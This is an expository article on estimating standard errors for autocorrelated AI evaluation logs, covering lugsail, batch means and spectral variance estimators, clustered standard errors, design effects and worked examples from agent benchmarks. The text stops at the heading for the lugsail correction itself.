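# Lugsail variance estimators for standard errors on autocorrelated AI evaluation results

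## What a standard error must measure when results are correlated

A lugsail variance estimator estimates the uncertainty of an average when the data are in sequence and nearby values tend to be similar. *Lugsail lag windows for estimating time-average covariance matrices* (Vats and Flegal, 2020) introduced the method for time series and computer simulation, where the standard estimates are too small under strong correlation. The same problem can occur in evaluations of AI systems. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over many steps, may spend hours in one environment. If a corrupted file causes one job to fail, it may still be there five minutes later, making another failure more likely.

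The standard error of the average score is the standard deviation that the average would have if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times. Evaluators report it directly or use it to compute a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

A rollout (or run) is one execution of an agent on a task or in an environment, from start to stop, and its ordered steps form its trajectory. An evaluation log lists scores in the order the evaluation produced them. The scores may come from successive steps of one long rollout or from many rollouts. In either case, the standard error depends on whether scores near each other in the list are correlated.

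### A log of 900 results

Suppose an agent works through 900 jobs in one long rollout, a checker marks each job pass (1) or fail (0), and 60% pass. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual standard error for pass/fail scores, the square root of (pass rate × fail rate / n). Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 900) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 63%. The paper derives the formula for questions drawn independently from a large pool, an assumption that fits many question-and-answer benchmarks reasonably well but fits this agent's jobs poorly.

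In this example, the results follow a two-state Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next result depend only on the present one. After a pass, the next job passes with probability 0.96. After a fail, it passes with probability 0.06. The long-run pass rate is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6, as required, but passes now come in stretches of 25 on average and failures in stretches of about 17. A log of 900 results holds only about 22 stretches of each kind, so it should not be counted as 900 independent pieces of evidence.

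The autocovariance R(k) puts a number on this. It is the expected product of two scores' deviations from the true mean, for scores k places apart (k is the lag). At lag 0 it is just the variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the present score is Y, the expected next score is 0.6 + 0.9 × (Y − 0.6), which gives back the 0.96 and the 0.06. Each further place shrinks the remaining deviation by another factor of 0.9, so

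R(k) = 0.24 × 0.9^k.

The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between scores k places apart, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. In this log, the autocorrelation at lag 1, written rho, is 0.9.

The variance of an average follows from counting pairs. The variance of a sum of n scores is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs. Of these, n pair a score with itself, and for every lag k there are 2(n − k) pairs that lie k places apart. Dividing by n² gives

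Var(average) = (1/n) × [ R(0) + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × R(k) ],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. For independent scores every term but R(0) vanishes and the formula reduces to the familiar variance over n. For a long log, the factor (1 − k/n) is close to 1 at every lag where R(k) still matters, and the bracket approaches R(0) + 2 × [R(1) + R(2) + …]. This limit is the long-run variance: the sum of the autocovariances at all lags, positive and negative.

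In the 900-result log the series 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … adds up to 9, so the long-run variance is 0.24 × (1 + 2 × 9) = 0.24 × 19 = 4.56. Divided by 900 and put under a square root, that is 0.071. The true standard error is 7.1 points, more than four times the independent-data figure. (Keeping the factor (1 − k/n) changes the 19 to 18.8 and leaves the 7.1 as it is.)

The same fact is often expressed as an effective sample size, which is the number of independent scores that would give an equally precise average. For a single quantity, Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia (2024) define it in *Implementing MCMC* as n times the ratio of the ordinary variance to the long-run variance. When the autocorrelation at lag k is rho^k, as in this log, the effective sample size equals n × (1 − rho) / (1 + rho), which is about 47 for the 900 results here.

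Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a confidence interval contains the true value, and an interval is honest if its coverage is at least the stated level. The interval from 57% to 63% is far from honest, because with a true standard error of 7.1 points, intervals of that width would contain the true pass rate in only about 35% of repetitions. An interval computed from the true standard error runs from 46% to 74%. It easily includes a pass rate of 66%, which the first interval would appear to rule out.

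### Stationarity and mixing

The discussion so far has assumed that the autocovariances are known. An evaluator must estimate them from a single log, which is possible only if different parts of the log have the same statistical properties.

Part of that requirement is stationarity, which means that the statistical behaviour of the process does not depend on position in the log. The pass rate, the spread and the correlations between neighbouring results are the same around result 50 as around result 850, although individual stretches can still look very different. An unannounced model update halfway through or an agent that improves with practice would break stationarity.

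Starting conditions matter little for a chain like this one. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia note that if the central limit theorem for a Markov chain holds from one starting distribution, it holds from all of them. Always starting the evaluation in a clean environment, where the first job is certain to pass, would raise the expected average of the 900-result log by only about 0.4 points.

The theory also requires mixing, which means that results far apart in the log become nearly independent, and that they do so fast enough. Without mixing, a longer log may not add information. Suppose an agent either corrupts its workspace on the first job or never does, and this determines every later result. Over many repetitions, each position in the log has the same pass rate, so the process can be stationary, but a single log of any length contains only one independent observation.

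Several definitions of mixing exist. Vats and Flegal use the alpha-mixing coefficient. Take any event A that depends only on the log up to some position, and any event B that depends only on the log from m places later onwards. Then

α(m) = the largest possible value of | P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) |,

taken over all such events and all positions (strictly, the supremum). Independence would make the difference zero, and the process is alpha-mixing if α(m) goes to zero as the gap m grows. For the two-state chain the coefficient works out as 0.24 × 0.9^m, the same as the autocovariance. At a gap of 50 it is already about 0.001.

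Under the central limit theorem for dependent data, √n × (average − true mean) approaches a normal distribution whose variance is the long-run variance, which justifies the 1.96. The theorem needs a stationary process, scores with slightly more than a finite variance (a finite moment of order 2 + δ for some positive δ), and a mixing coefficient that falls quickly enough. The heavier the tails of the scores, the faster the mixing must be. Vats and Flegal, who also need the condition for their results on the variance estimators, require α(m) to shrink faster than m raised to the power −(q + 1 + ε)(1 + 2/δ), for some small positive ε. The number q depends on the estimator and is 1 for the simplest ones. Pass/fail scores have finite moments of every order, so δ can be arbitrarily large, and for q = 1 the required rate is only slightly faster than 1/m². The two-state chain easily meets this condition.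 Scores such as cost or completion time need more care because a few enormous jobs can give them heavy tails.

A finite log is never enough to prove that a process mixes, though. If an agent switches between good and bad regimes about once every 5,000 jobs, 900 results will probably come from a single regime and show no sign of the switching.

### Estimating the long-run variance from one log

The sample autocovariance at lag k, written R̂(k), is the sum of the products (score − average) × (score k places later − average), divided by n. Added over all lags (positive, negative and zero), these autocovariances always come to exactly zero, because deviations from the log's own average sum to zero. The full sum is therefore useless as an estimate, so an estimator has to give distant lags less weight.

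The spectral variance estimator does it with weights:

estimate(b) = Σ w(k/b) × R̂(k), summed over all lags k from −(n − 1) to n − 1.

The function w is the lag window. The best-known choice, the Bartlett window, equals 1 at lag zero and falls linearly to 0 at lag b in both directions. With b = 30, the autocovariance at lag 10 gets a weight of two thirds, and those at lag 30 and beyond get zero weight.

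The batch means estimator avoids autocovariances altogether. It cuts the log into a consecutive blocks of b scores each, so that n = ab, and measures how much the block averages vary:

estimate(b) = b/(a − 1) × Σ (block average − overall average)².

If the blocks are much longer than the range over which results are correlated, their averages are nearly independent, and each has a variance of roughly the long-run variance divided by b. Multiplying by b therefore gives the long-run variance. Vats and Flegal set b to the square root of n in their batch means simulations, which for 900 results would mean 30 blocks of 30. The two approaches are closely related. Vats and Flegal use a general family of weighted batch means estimators, which gives the plain batch means formula above when the Bartlett window is used.

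Both estimators tend to underestimate the variance when correlation is strong and positive. The lugsail correction computes one of them twice on the same log, with a larger and a smaller b, and combines the results to cancel the underestimation or deliberately overestimate instead.

### Where these methods come from

Several fields needed the long-run variance and gave it different names. Econometricians need it for regressions on data ordered in time, where the errors in one quarter resemble those in the last. They now routinely use Whitney Newey and Kenneth West's 1987 estimator, which is the Bartlett-window estimator applied to regression errors. They call such methods HAC, for "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent". Engineers need the long-run variance in steady-state simulation. For example, they might simulate a queue for a very long time and want the precision of the average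 waiting time, when each customer's wait depends on the one before.

The lugsail work has been followed most closely in research on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that explore a probability distribution by taking small random steps, so successive draws are correlated. Flegal and Jones (2010), in *Batch means and spectral variance estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo*, established conditions under which both kinds of estimator converge to the right value as the simulation grows. The correlations can be severe. In one of Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia's examples, a sampler deliberately set to take small steps produces 50,000 draws with a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.98, and the estimated effective sample size is 386.

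Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal (2026), in *Inference Optimal Long Run Variance Estimation with Lugsail Kernels*, observe that these fields share the underlying problem of stationary data with serial correlation of unknown form. An evaluation log is also data of this kind, if it is stationary.

### The state of practice in AI evaluation

The autocorrelation in real evaluation data depends heavily on what the score measures. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured 66 metrics turn by turn in 202 conversations between people and chatbots, a total of 11,639 pairs of turns. The average lag-1 autocorrelation (rho) ranged from 0.057, for a measure of how far the text's meaning moves from one turn to the next, to 0.928 for running totals. The running totals' 11,639 observations are equivalent to about 435 independent ones by the formula n × (1 − rho) / (1 + rho). Of 81 associations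 between a metric and a label that were significant assuming independence, 34 were no longer significant after correction.

The exact figures deserve some caution because the data come from five German-speaking users, and Schessl applies a formula for averages to correlations with a label, where the label's own persistence also matters. Still, associations that survived the correction replicated more often in a held-out set of conversations (57%) than those that did not (30%). Schessl also surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics from 2020 to 2025 and found that 26 made no correction for dependence over time.

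Benchmarks made of separate questions mostly use the independent-data formula, or a clustered standard error where questions or rollouts fall into groups. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long-context abilities, uses the independent-data formula for six of its components and clustered standard errors for two whose questions share a base text. Grouping is often the more pressing problem. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an intra-task correlation of 0.80 in one collection of agent rollouts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

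Time-series corrections are standard in a few areas of AI evaluation that use dated data, such as weather forecasting. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper on Google DeepMind's forecasting model, compares the model with a conventional system on about 730 forecasts from one year and fits a simple model of the autocorrelation in the score differences. The correction multiplies the standard errors by between 1.21 and 6.75, which makes the 730 forecasts equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones. The factor for the 900-result log, 4.4, falls within that range. A later test of the same model, *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), finds that 244 forecasts are equivalent to 90 to 215 independent ones. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula that gives the 900-result log an effective sample size of 47. These corrections all rely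 on a parametric model of the dependence, usually with one or two coefficients, which batch means and spectral estimators do not need.

The other area is trading agents, where researchers already use the general estimators. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether more reasoning improves a language model's stock picks. They had 808,800 predictions but based their main tests on 241 daily differences in portfolio return, with a Newey-West correction at five lags. Each position stays open for five days, so neighbouring days share holdings, which builds in some correlation. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses the same method with four lags, and Aldridge (2026), in *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies*, proposes using a HAC variance to audit a strategy from a single observed sequence of its decisions. Windows of four or five lags may well suit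 daily returns, but they would be far too short for the 900-result log, in which the correlation at lag five is still 0.59.

No published AI evaluation appears to have used a lugsail estimator as of December 2026, although one in an appendix could easily escape notice. The nearest uses in machine learning are in training, where *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference* (2023) and *Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) both apply lugsail batch means to a model's successive parameter values to put confidence intervals on the fitted parameters. Even plain batch means is rare in evaluation, and it is sometimes used where it isn't needed. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to assess a healthcare policy on 55,000 simulated trajectories that are independent of one another, so there is no autocorrelation for it to capture.

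It is still an open question whether lugsail intervals achieve their stated coverage for AI evaluation scores. The evidence for them comes from easier settings, such as MCMC. An MCMC user who finds the interval too wide can usually run the sampler to 200,000 draws, while an evaluator may have 900 results and no budget for more. The sampler also follows fixed rules chosen to make it converge to one stable distribution, whereas agents, and the websites and software they work with, aren't designed to do that.

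## Deciding whether a log needs a time-series standard error

Many evaluation logs don't need a lugsail estimator. When scores are correlated because they come from the same task, a clustered standard error deals with the correlation. It lets scores within a group be correlated and treats the groups as independent. A time-series method may miss this kind of correlation altogether. The long-run variance is for logs in which one system carries something over from one moment to the next. An evaluator can usually tell which case applies in two steps:

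1. Name the quantity that the average should estimate: the score on this fixed set of tasks, the score on a wider population of tasks, or the long-run average of a system that keeps running.
2. Ask whether the order of the log carries meaning. If shuffling the tasks would lose nothing, use a clustered standard error (or, for a fixed task set, only the variation among rollouts of the same task). If one system ran on through time, and its earlier work could affect its later work, use a long-run variance.

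### What the average should estimate

Suppose an agent attempts 32 tasks 8 times each, and half of the 256 rollouts pass. Every rollout starts in a fresh copy of its environment. Some tasks are easy for the agent and others are nearly impossible, so two rollouts of one task usually end the same way. The intraclass correlation measures this tendency. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

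ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance of the tasks' true pass rates and σ_w² is the average variance among repeated rollouts of one task. A pass/fail score with a 50% pass rate has a total variance of 0.25. If the intraclass correlation is 0.80, then 0.20 of that variance lies between tasks and 0.05 within them.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of the average in the same way. For G tasks with m rollouts each,

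Var(average) = σ_b²/G + σ_w²/(Gm).

The term σ_b²/G is the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. It is needed if the result should hold for a wider population, such as all similar web-navigation tasks. The standard error is then √(0.20/32 + 0.05/256) = 0.080, or 8.0 points. For a claim about these 32 tasks alone, repeating the evaluation would reuse the same tasks, so the term drops out and the standard error is √(0.05/256) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. The independent-data formula gives 3.1 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

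When tasks are sampled from a known, finite pool, survey statisticians multiply the between-group term by the share of groups that the sample left out. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this correction on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software-engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu predicted how the spread of a 40-task score changes when the tasks come from only a few repositories. Without the correction, the predictions were 25 to 35% too high.

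The best measurements of noise on a fixed task set also come from SWE-bench Verified. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The configurations combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two sampling temperatures. Across runs of the same configuration, the pass rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The noise remained even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic. Two runs of the same task typically began to differ within the first 1% of their text, and small differences in wording sometimes grew into different approaches.

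One of these configurations had an average pass rate of 34.4% and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, which together imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard error for these 500 tasks from 1.5 points to about 0.5. For a wider population of similar tasks, it only falls from 2.1 points to about 1.6, because reruns add no new tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement about 36, but these figures are for improvements on the 500 tasks, not on the wider population.

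How the evaluator combines rollouts can also change the quantity being estimated. In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed simulated a classifier that is right 70% of the time and compared several ways to compute confidence intervals from repeated runs. One method took the majority answer of the runs on each input. With five runs on each of 200 inputs, its 95% intervals contained 70% in none of 2,000 trials. The majority answer is right more often than a single run (about 78% of the time with three runs and two possible answers), so the intervals were centred on the accuracy of the majority vote rather than that of the classifier.

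If an agent has handled a support queue for a month, the natural quantity to estimate is the average its scores would settle at if it kept working under the same conditions. This average exists only if the process is stationary. Because a system that keeps running has no task set to redraw, the standard error should describe how much the observed average would vary from one month of operation to another.

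### Whether the order carries meaning

A log's autocorrelation depends on the order of its scores, so it can't by itself show whether the log needs a time-series standard error. When the 256 scores are sorted by task, 224 of the 255 neighbouring pairs come from the same task, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.70. In random order it is about 0.02. The order doesn't change the average or its true standard error. Shuffling spreads the covariance thinly over all 255 lags, so no lag window can detect it.

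Batch means on the shuffled log would give, on average, 0.98 times the ordinary variance at any block length, but the correct multiple for a wider population of tasks is 6.6. The lugsail correction doesn't help here because it uses the difference between the estimates at two block lengths, and those estimates are the same on average.

A clustered standard error doesn't work on one long rollout. The whole rollout is a single cluster, and the deviations from its average sum to zero, so the formula returns exactly zero. Cutting the rollout into consecutive blocks and treating each block as a cluster avoids this, and is the same as using the batch means estimator.

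The evaluator therefore has to know how the evaluation ran. If the software resets the environment before every rollout and the agent keeps no memory between rollouts, the order of the log usually depends only on scheduling. The scores may still vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across repeated runs from the same starting state. The clustered formula already includes this variation within a task.

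Resets don't remove every connection between rollouts, however. A search service may be down for an hour, a cache may return an earlier answer, or a provider may update the model partway through. The clustered formula assumes that different tasks are independent, which is false when an outage hits twenty tasks at once. Engineers at Indeed explicitly assume that their runs have no such carry-over.

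The evaluator should ideally run the rollouts in random order and record when each one started. They can then subtract each task's average from its scores and compute the autocorrelation of what remains, in order of execution. With 256 rollouts, a lag-1 value beyond about ±0.12 would be surprising if execution order had no effect on scores. If all 8 rollouts of a task ran back to back, this check can't tell whether their low scores came from a hard task or a temporary problem during the run.

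Four kinds of log cover most cases:

| Log | Why scores resemble each other | Does order matter? | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks with repeated rollouts | Rollouts of one task share its difficulty | No, if each rollout starts fresh | Clustered by task |
| Turns within many conversations | Each turn responds to earlier turns | Only inside a conversation | Clustered by conversation, or by user if users are numerous enough |
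| One long-running agent | Files, memory and the environment persist | Yes | From the long-run variance |
| Repeated daily tests | The system and its surroundings change slowly | Yes, between days | From the long-run variance of the daily averages |

Daily tests bring extra complications, such as model updates and missing days, which a later section takes up.

### The clustered standard error

Miller gave the standard formula for language-model evaluations in 2024. Write s_ic for score i in group c, s̄ for the overall average, n for the number of scores and SE for the independent-data standard error. Then

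SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ].

The triple sum takes every pair of scores in the same group and multiplies their deviations from the average. If rollouts of a task tend to pass or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

The clustered formula and a lag-window estimator of the long-run variance both add up covariances between pairs of scores. The clustered formula includes only pairs from the same task, and all of them, however far apart they are in the log. The lag window includes pairs that are close together in the log, whatever task they belong to.

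When every task has the same number of rollouts, an evaluator can get almost the same result more simply by averaging each task's rollouts and dividing the standard deviation of the 32 averages by √32. For 32 tasks, the two results differ by less than 2%. Batch means also gives this simpler answer if the evaluator sorts the log by task and sets the batch size to 8, which is why aligning batches with tasks matters when choosing a batch size.

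The correction can be large even for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. For Anthropic models on three of them, Miller computed both clustered standard errors and standard errors that treat questions as independent. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

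Miller also warned against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent observations. Mustahsan and colleagues repeat the warning when they discuss intraclass correlation, but the confidence interval they recommend makes this mistake by dividing the variance by the total number of rollouts. Most of their experiments use 64 rollouts per question. With that many rollouts and the intraclass correlations they report for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the interval would be 4.5 to 7 times too narrow for generalizing to a wider population of questions.

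Evaluation software may not make the correction by default. In 2024, Miller found that the built-in `stderr()` metric in Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, computed the independent-data standard error, and that OpenAI's evals framework used a bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the scores at random. These packages change often, so it is worth testing the installed version by copying every rollout once, keeping the copies under the same task label, and recomputing the standard error. The copies contain no new information, so a clustered standard error stays the same. If the reported standard error falls by about 29%, the software is treating rollouts as independent.

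Indeed's engineers recommend resampling whole inputs with all their runs, which is the bootstrap version of clustering. In their simulation with 200 inputs and five runs each, the resulting intervals had 95.2% coverage, and a normal interval computed from the input averages had 94.7%. Also resampling the runs within each input made the intervals too wide, with 98.9% coverage. But the simulation is an easy test of clustering because its intraclass correlation was only about 0.025.

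### How much information repeated rollouts add

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Dividing the two-part variance above by the variance for independent scores gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

For 32 tasks with 8 rollouts each and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.80, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.80 = 6.6. The effective sample size of the 256 rollouts is therefore 256 / 6.6, or about 39. More rollouts of the same tasks would barely increase it, because with G tasks and m rollouts per task, it approaches G / ICC = 32 / 0.80 = 40 as m grows.

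*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, from September 2026, contains almost exactly this case. It reports intraclass correlations between 0.25 and 0.81 in six collections of agent rollouts. A seventh, with only 21 rollouts, had a correlation of zero. One collection has 256 rollouts of 32 small web tasks, with a correlation of 0.81 and an effective sample size of 38. Another has twice as many rollouts of 32 such tasks and a correlation of 0.80, but its effective sample size is only 39. The most extreme collection has 520 terminal sessions on 13 tasks, equivalent to 30 independent sessions. By contrast, 899 code-repair rollouts are equivalent to 459 independent ones because they cover 382 tasks.

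With a fixed budget, adding tasks is therefore better than repeating them. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to allocate 400 rollouts when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Some repetition is still useful, because one rollout per task isn't enough to estimate the intraclass correlation.

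An evaluator can't safely use one agent's intraclass correlation for another. On the hardest level of GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.304 for GPT-4o with search, which answered 6.6% of questions correctly, and 0.629 for GPT-5 with search, which answered 44.2% correctly.

The choice of group also matters. Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 between mathematics problems generated from the same template, and only 0.037 between SWE-bench tasks from the same repository. Even a correlation of 0.037 makes the standard error 31% larger with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, because the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.037 = 1.7. For such a sample, Qiu measured a spread 25% larger than for 40 randomly chosen tasks. When groups are nested, such as rollouts within tasks within repositories, an evaluator who wants to generalise to new repositories should cluster by repository, provided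 there are enough of them.

### When there are too few groups

Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups, and having many rollouts doesn't make up for having too few groups. Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 50, 20 or 10 templates and computed 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, which gave coverage of 97%, 93% and 85% respectively. Intervals that ignored the templates did much worse, with 51% coverage at 10 templates. On SWE-bench, resampling whole repositories gave 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one.

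Qiu uses the intraclass correlation from earlier results to calculate the design effect, then multiplies the independent-data standard error by its square root. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores in the mathematics test, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. It did not work for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%.

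Small samples can make confidence intervals unreliable even without clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated pass/fail benchmarks with between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. If every answer is right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

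For independent pass/fail scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, neither of which accounts for clusters. The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 1 and has a nonzero width even when every answer is right. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely and takes its limits from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures.

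In their simulations with grouped questions, clustered standard errors also gave poor coverage when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had coverage close to the stated level at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because its model and prior were the ones that generated the data. But in further tests where the true pass rates did not follow the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as the usual intervals. In the 32-task example, the relevant sample size is 32, well within the range where this warning applies.

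*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* gives an example of what can go wrong when a certificate assumes independence. In the study, a language model judge automatically rejects rollouts it classifies as failed and leaves the rest to a human. The certificate is meant to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the share of wrong rejections stays within a chosen error budget. On the collection of 512 web rollouts, with a budget of 20%, a certificate that assumed independence let the judge decide 98% of cases. When the researchers resampled the tasks, the error exceeded the budget in 17.5% of resamples, well above the intended 5%.

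The design effect largely explains this figure. Only 16% of the rollouts had succeeded, so a judge that rejects nearly all of them is wrong about 15% of the time. If the 512 rollouts were independent, that error rate would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and the 20% limit would be about three standard errors above it. With an effective sample size of 39, the standard error is nearly 6 points, and the limit is less than one standard error away. The error rate would then exceed the limit by chance in roughly one resample in five.

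The 17.5% comes from one collection, so it is limited evidence of how often such certificates fail. With a budget of 10%, the rate on that collection was 6.9%, and on the other collections it was never above 3.2%. The researchers also simulated data to resemble the problem collection, and the independent-data certificate failed in only 0.3% of those trials. Part of the reason is that the certificate includes a strict allowance for testing 40 possible thresholds, which gives it slack that an ordinary confidence interval lacks.

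### Turns within conversations

Turns in a conversation are correlated in both ways, because each turn responds to earlier ones and all of them belong to the same conversation. But conversations rarely need a lugsail estimator. One example is Schessl's study of 202 conversations, which tests whether turn-by-turn metrics correlate with labels such as whether the assistant is being manipulative.

Of Schessl's 81 associations, 34 did not survive correction because they failed at least one of two stricter tests. One test replaces the number of turns with the effective sample size, n × (1 − rho) / (1 + rho). The other resamples whole conversations 2,000 times and recomputes the correlation each time.

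The effective-sample-size formula assumes a first-order autoregression, in which each value depends directly only on the one before and the autocorrelation at lag k is rho^k. Running totals and 20-turn rolling averages don't fit this model. Even when both series in a correlation are first-order autoregressions, the appropriate formula replaces rho with the product of their lag-1 autocorrelations. For a metric with an autocorrelation of 0.928 and a label with 0.5, the product is 0.464, and the 11,639 turns are equivalent to about 4,260 independent ones, rather than the 435 from using 0.928 alone.

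If the labels had no autocorrelation, as when they are assigned at random, the test that treats turns as independent would be about right. Its false positive rate would stay near 5%, not the figure of about 70% that Schessl states.

Associations that failed the stricter tests still replicated 30% of the time, far more often than chance would produce, so not all of them are false. The losses also did not follow autocorrelation closely. For the manipulation label, all three rolling-window associations survived with an average autocorrelation of 0.91, while both compression-based ones disappeared with an average of 0.11. Each family is too small to show much about which metrics are safest.

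Even the corrected results could understate the uncertainty. Resampling conversations treats two conversations by the same person as independent. If each of the five users has a recognisable style, the number of independent groups is closer to five, which is too few for a clustered standard error. Conversations also range from 11 to 507 turn pairs, with a median of about 36, so a few long ones strongly influence the results.

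Resampling whole conversations is still the sounder of the two tests. It keeps each conversation intact, so it allows for any pattern of dependence between turns without a formula for the autocorrelation, a lag window or a batch size. With 202 separate conversations to compare, the problem that the lugsail estimator addresses doesn't arise. An evaluator who had only the 507-turn conversation would have nothing to resample and would need to estimate a long-run variance. Three or four conversations of that length would be too few to cluster reliably, so pooling the long-run variance estimates from each would make more sense.

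## Computing the lugsail estimate

The lugsail correction takes little arithmetic. It works because batch means and spectral estimators underestimate the variance by a predictable amount.

### Why batch means come out low

The batch means estimator takes the variance of the block averages and multiplies it by the block length b. Counting pairs inside one block, just as for the whole log, gives

b × Var(block average) = R(0) + 2 × Σ (1 − k/b) × R(k), summed over k from 1 to b − 1.

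The long-run variance counts every R(k) in full. The factor 1 − k/b appears because the variance of a block average leaves out the covariance between scores in different blocks. Almost every score in a long log has another score k places later, but for the last k scores in a block, that later score is in the next block. With blocks of 30, this excludes a third of the pairs that are ten places apart.

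The shortfall is therefore

long-run variance − b × Var(block average) = (2/b) × Σ k × R(k) + 2 × Σ R(k),

where the first sum runs over lags below b and the second over lags of b or more. If blocks are much longer than the range of the correlation, the second sum is tiny and the first hardly changes when it runs over all lags. The leading bias of batch means is then

Γ/b, with Γ = −2 × [1 × R(1) + 2 × R(2) + 3 × R(3) + …].

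Γ is negative when the correlations are positive. It weights each autocovariance by its lag, so long-lasting correlation biases the estimate much more than strong but brief correlation. With blocks of 30 and an autocorrelation of rho^k at lag k, the estimate is about 4% below the long-run variance when rho is 0.5 and about 32% below when rho is 0.9.

*Optimal Mean-Squared-Error Batch Sizes* showed that in long series the bias depends on the scores only through the variance of a single score and the lag-weighted sum of the autocorrelations. Earlier proofs needed scores with twelve finite moments and a stronger form of mixing, but Vats and Flegal proved the same formula under the weaker moment and alpha-mixing conditions described above.

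Batch means has a smaller loss too. The true mean is unknown, so the estimator measures each block average from the average of the whole log. The blocks determine that average, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean. Dividing by a − 1 instead of a makes up for this exactly if the a blocks are uncorrelated, but not if neighbouring blocks still resemble each other. Write V(m) for m times the variance of an average of m consecutive scores. The squared deviations of the block averages have an expected sum of a × [V(b)/b − V(n)/n], and multiplying by b/(a − 1) gives

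expected estimate(b) = [a × V(b) − V(n)] / (a − 1).

This formula is exact for any stationary log that divides evenly into blocks. Aktaran‐Kalaycı, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2007) derived exact expressions for batch means and several related estimators in *Exact expected values of variance estimators for simulation*. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia use the batch means expression to calculate the bias of lugsail estimators.

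### The same loss with a lag window

A spectral variance estimator's lag window shrinks the autocovariances directly, without using blocks. The Bartlett window multiplies the lag-k autocovariance by 1 − k/b, the same factor that block edges produce, so the estimator's leading bias is also Γ/b.

Other windows are flatter near lag zero. Close to zero, most windows behave like

w(x) ≈ 1 − g × |x|^q,

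where g and q are constants of the window. At lag k the estimator then loses a share g × (k/b)^q of the autocovariance, and adding up the losses gives a leading bias of

g × Γ_q / b^q, with Γ_q = −2 × Σ k^q × R(k).

For the Bartlett window and batch means, q and g are both 1. The Tukey-Hanning window, ½ + ½ cos(πx) up to x = 1, has q = 2 and g = π²/4. Doubling b halves the leading bias when q is 1 and quarters it when q is 2. But at a fixed b, the gain from q = 2 can be modest. In the 900-result log, the long-run variance is 19 times the variance of a single result. With b = 30, a Bartlett window retains 13.3 of that 19 and a Tukey-Hanning window retains 14.1.

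Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal separate this window bias from several smaller losses that a spectral estimator also has:

- Centring on the log's own average lowers each sample autocovariance by about the long-run variance divided by n. Over a Bartlett window, the total loss is about b/n of the long-run variance.
- The usual formula divides by n at every lag, although only n − k pairs exist at lag k. This shrinks the autocovariance by a further factor of 1 − k/n.
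- Lags beyond the end of the window contribute nothing, and lags beyond the end of the log cannot.

For the 900-result log with b = 30, centring lowers the expected Bartlett estimate by about 0.6 and dividing by n lowers it by about 0.1, taking it from 13.3 to about 12.5. The batch means estimate has an expected value of 13.1, because dividing by a − 1 offsets most of the reduction from centring.

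### The lugsail correction

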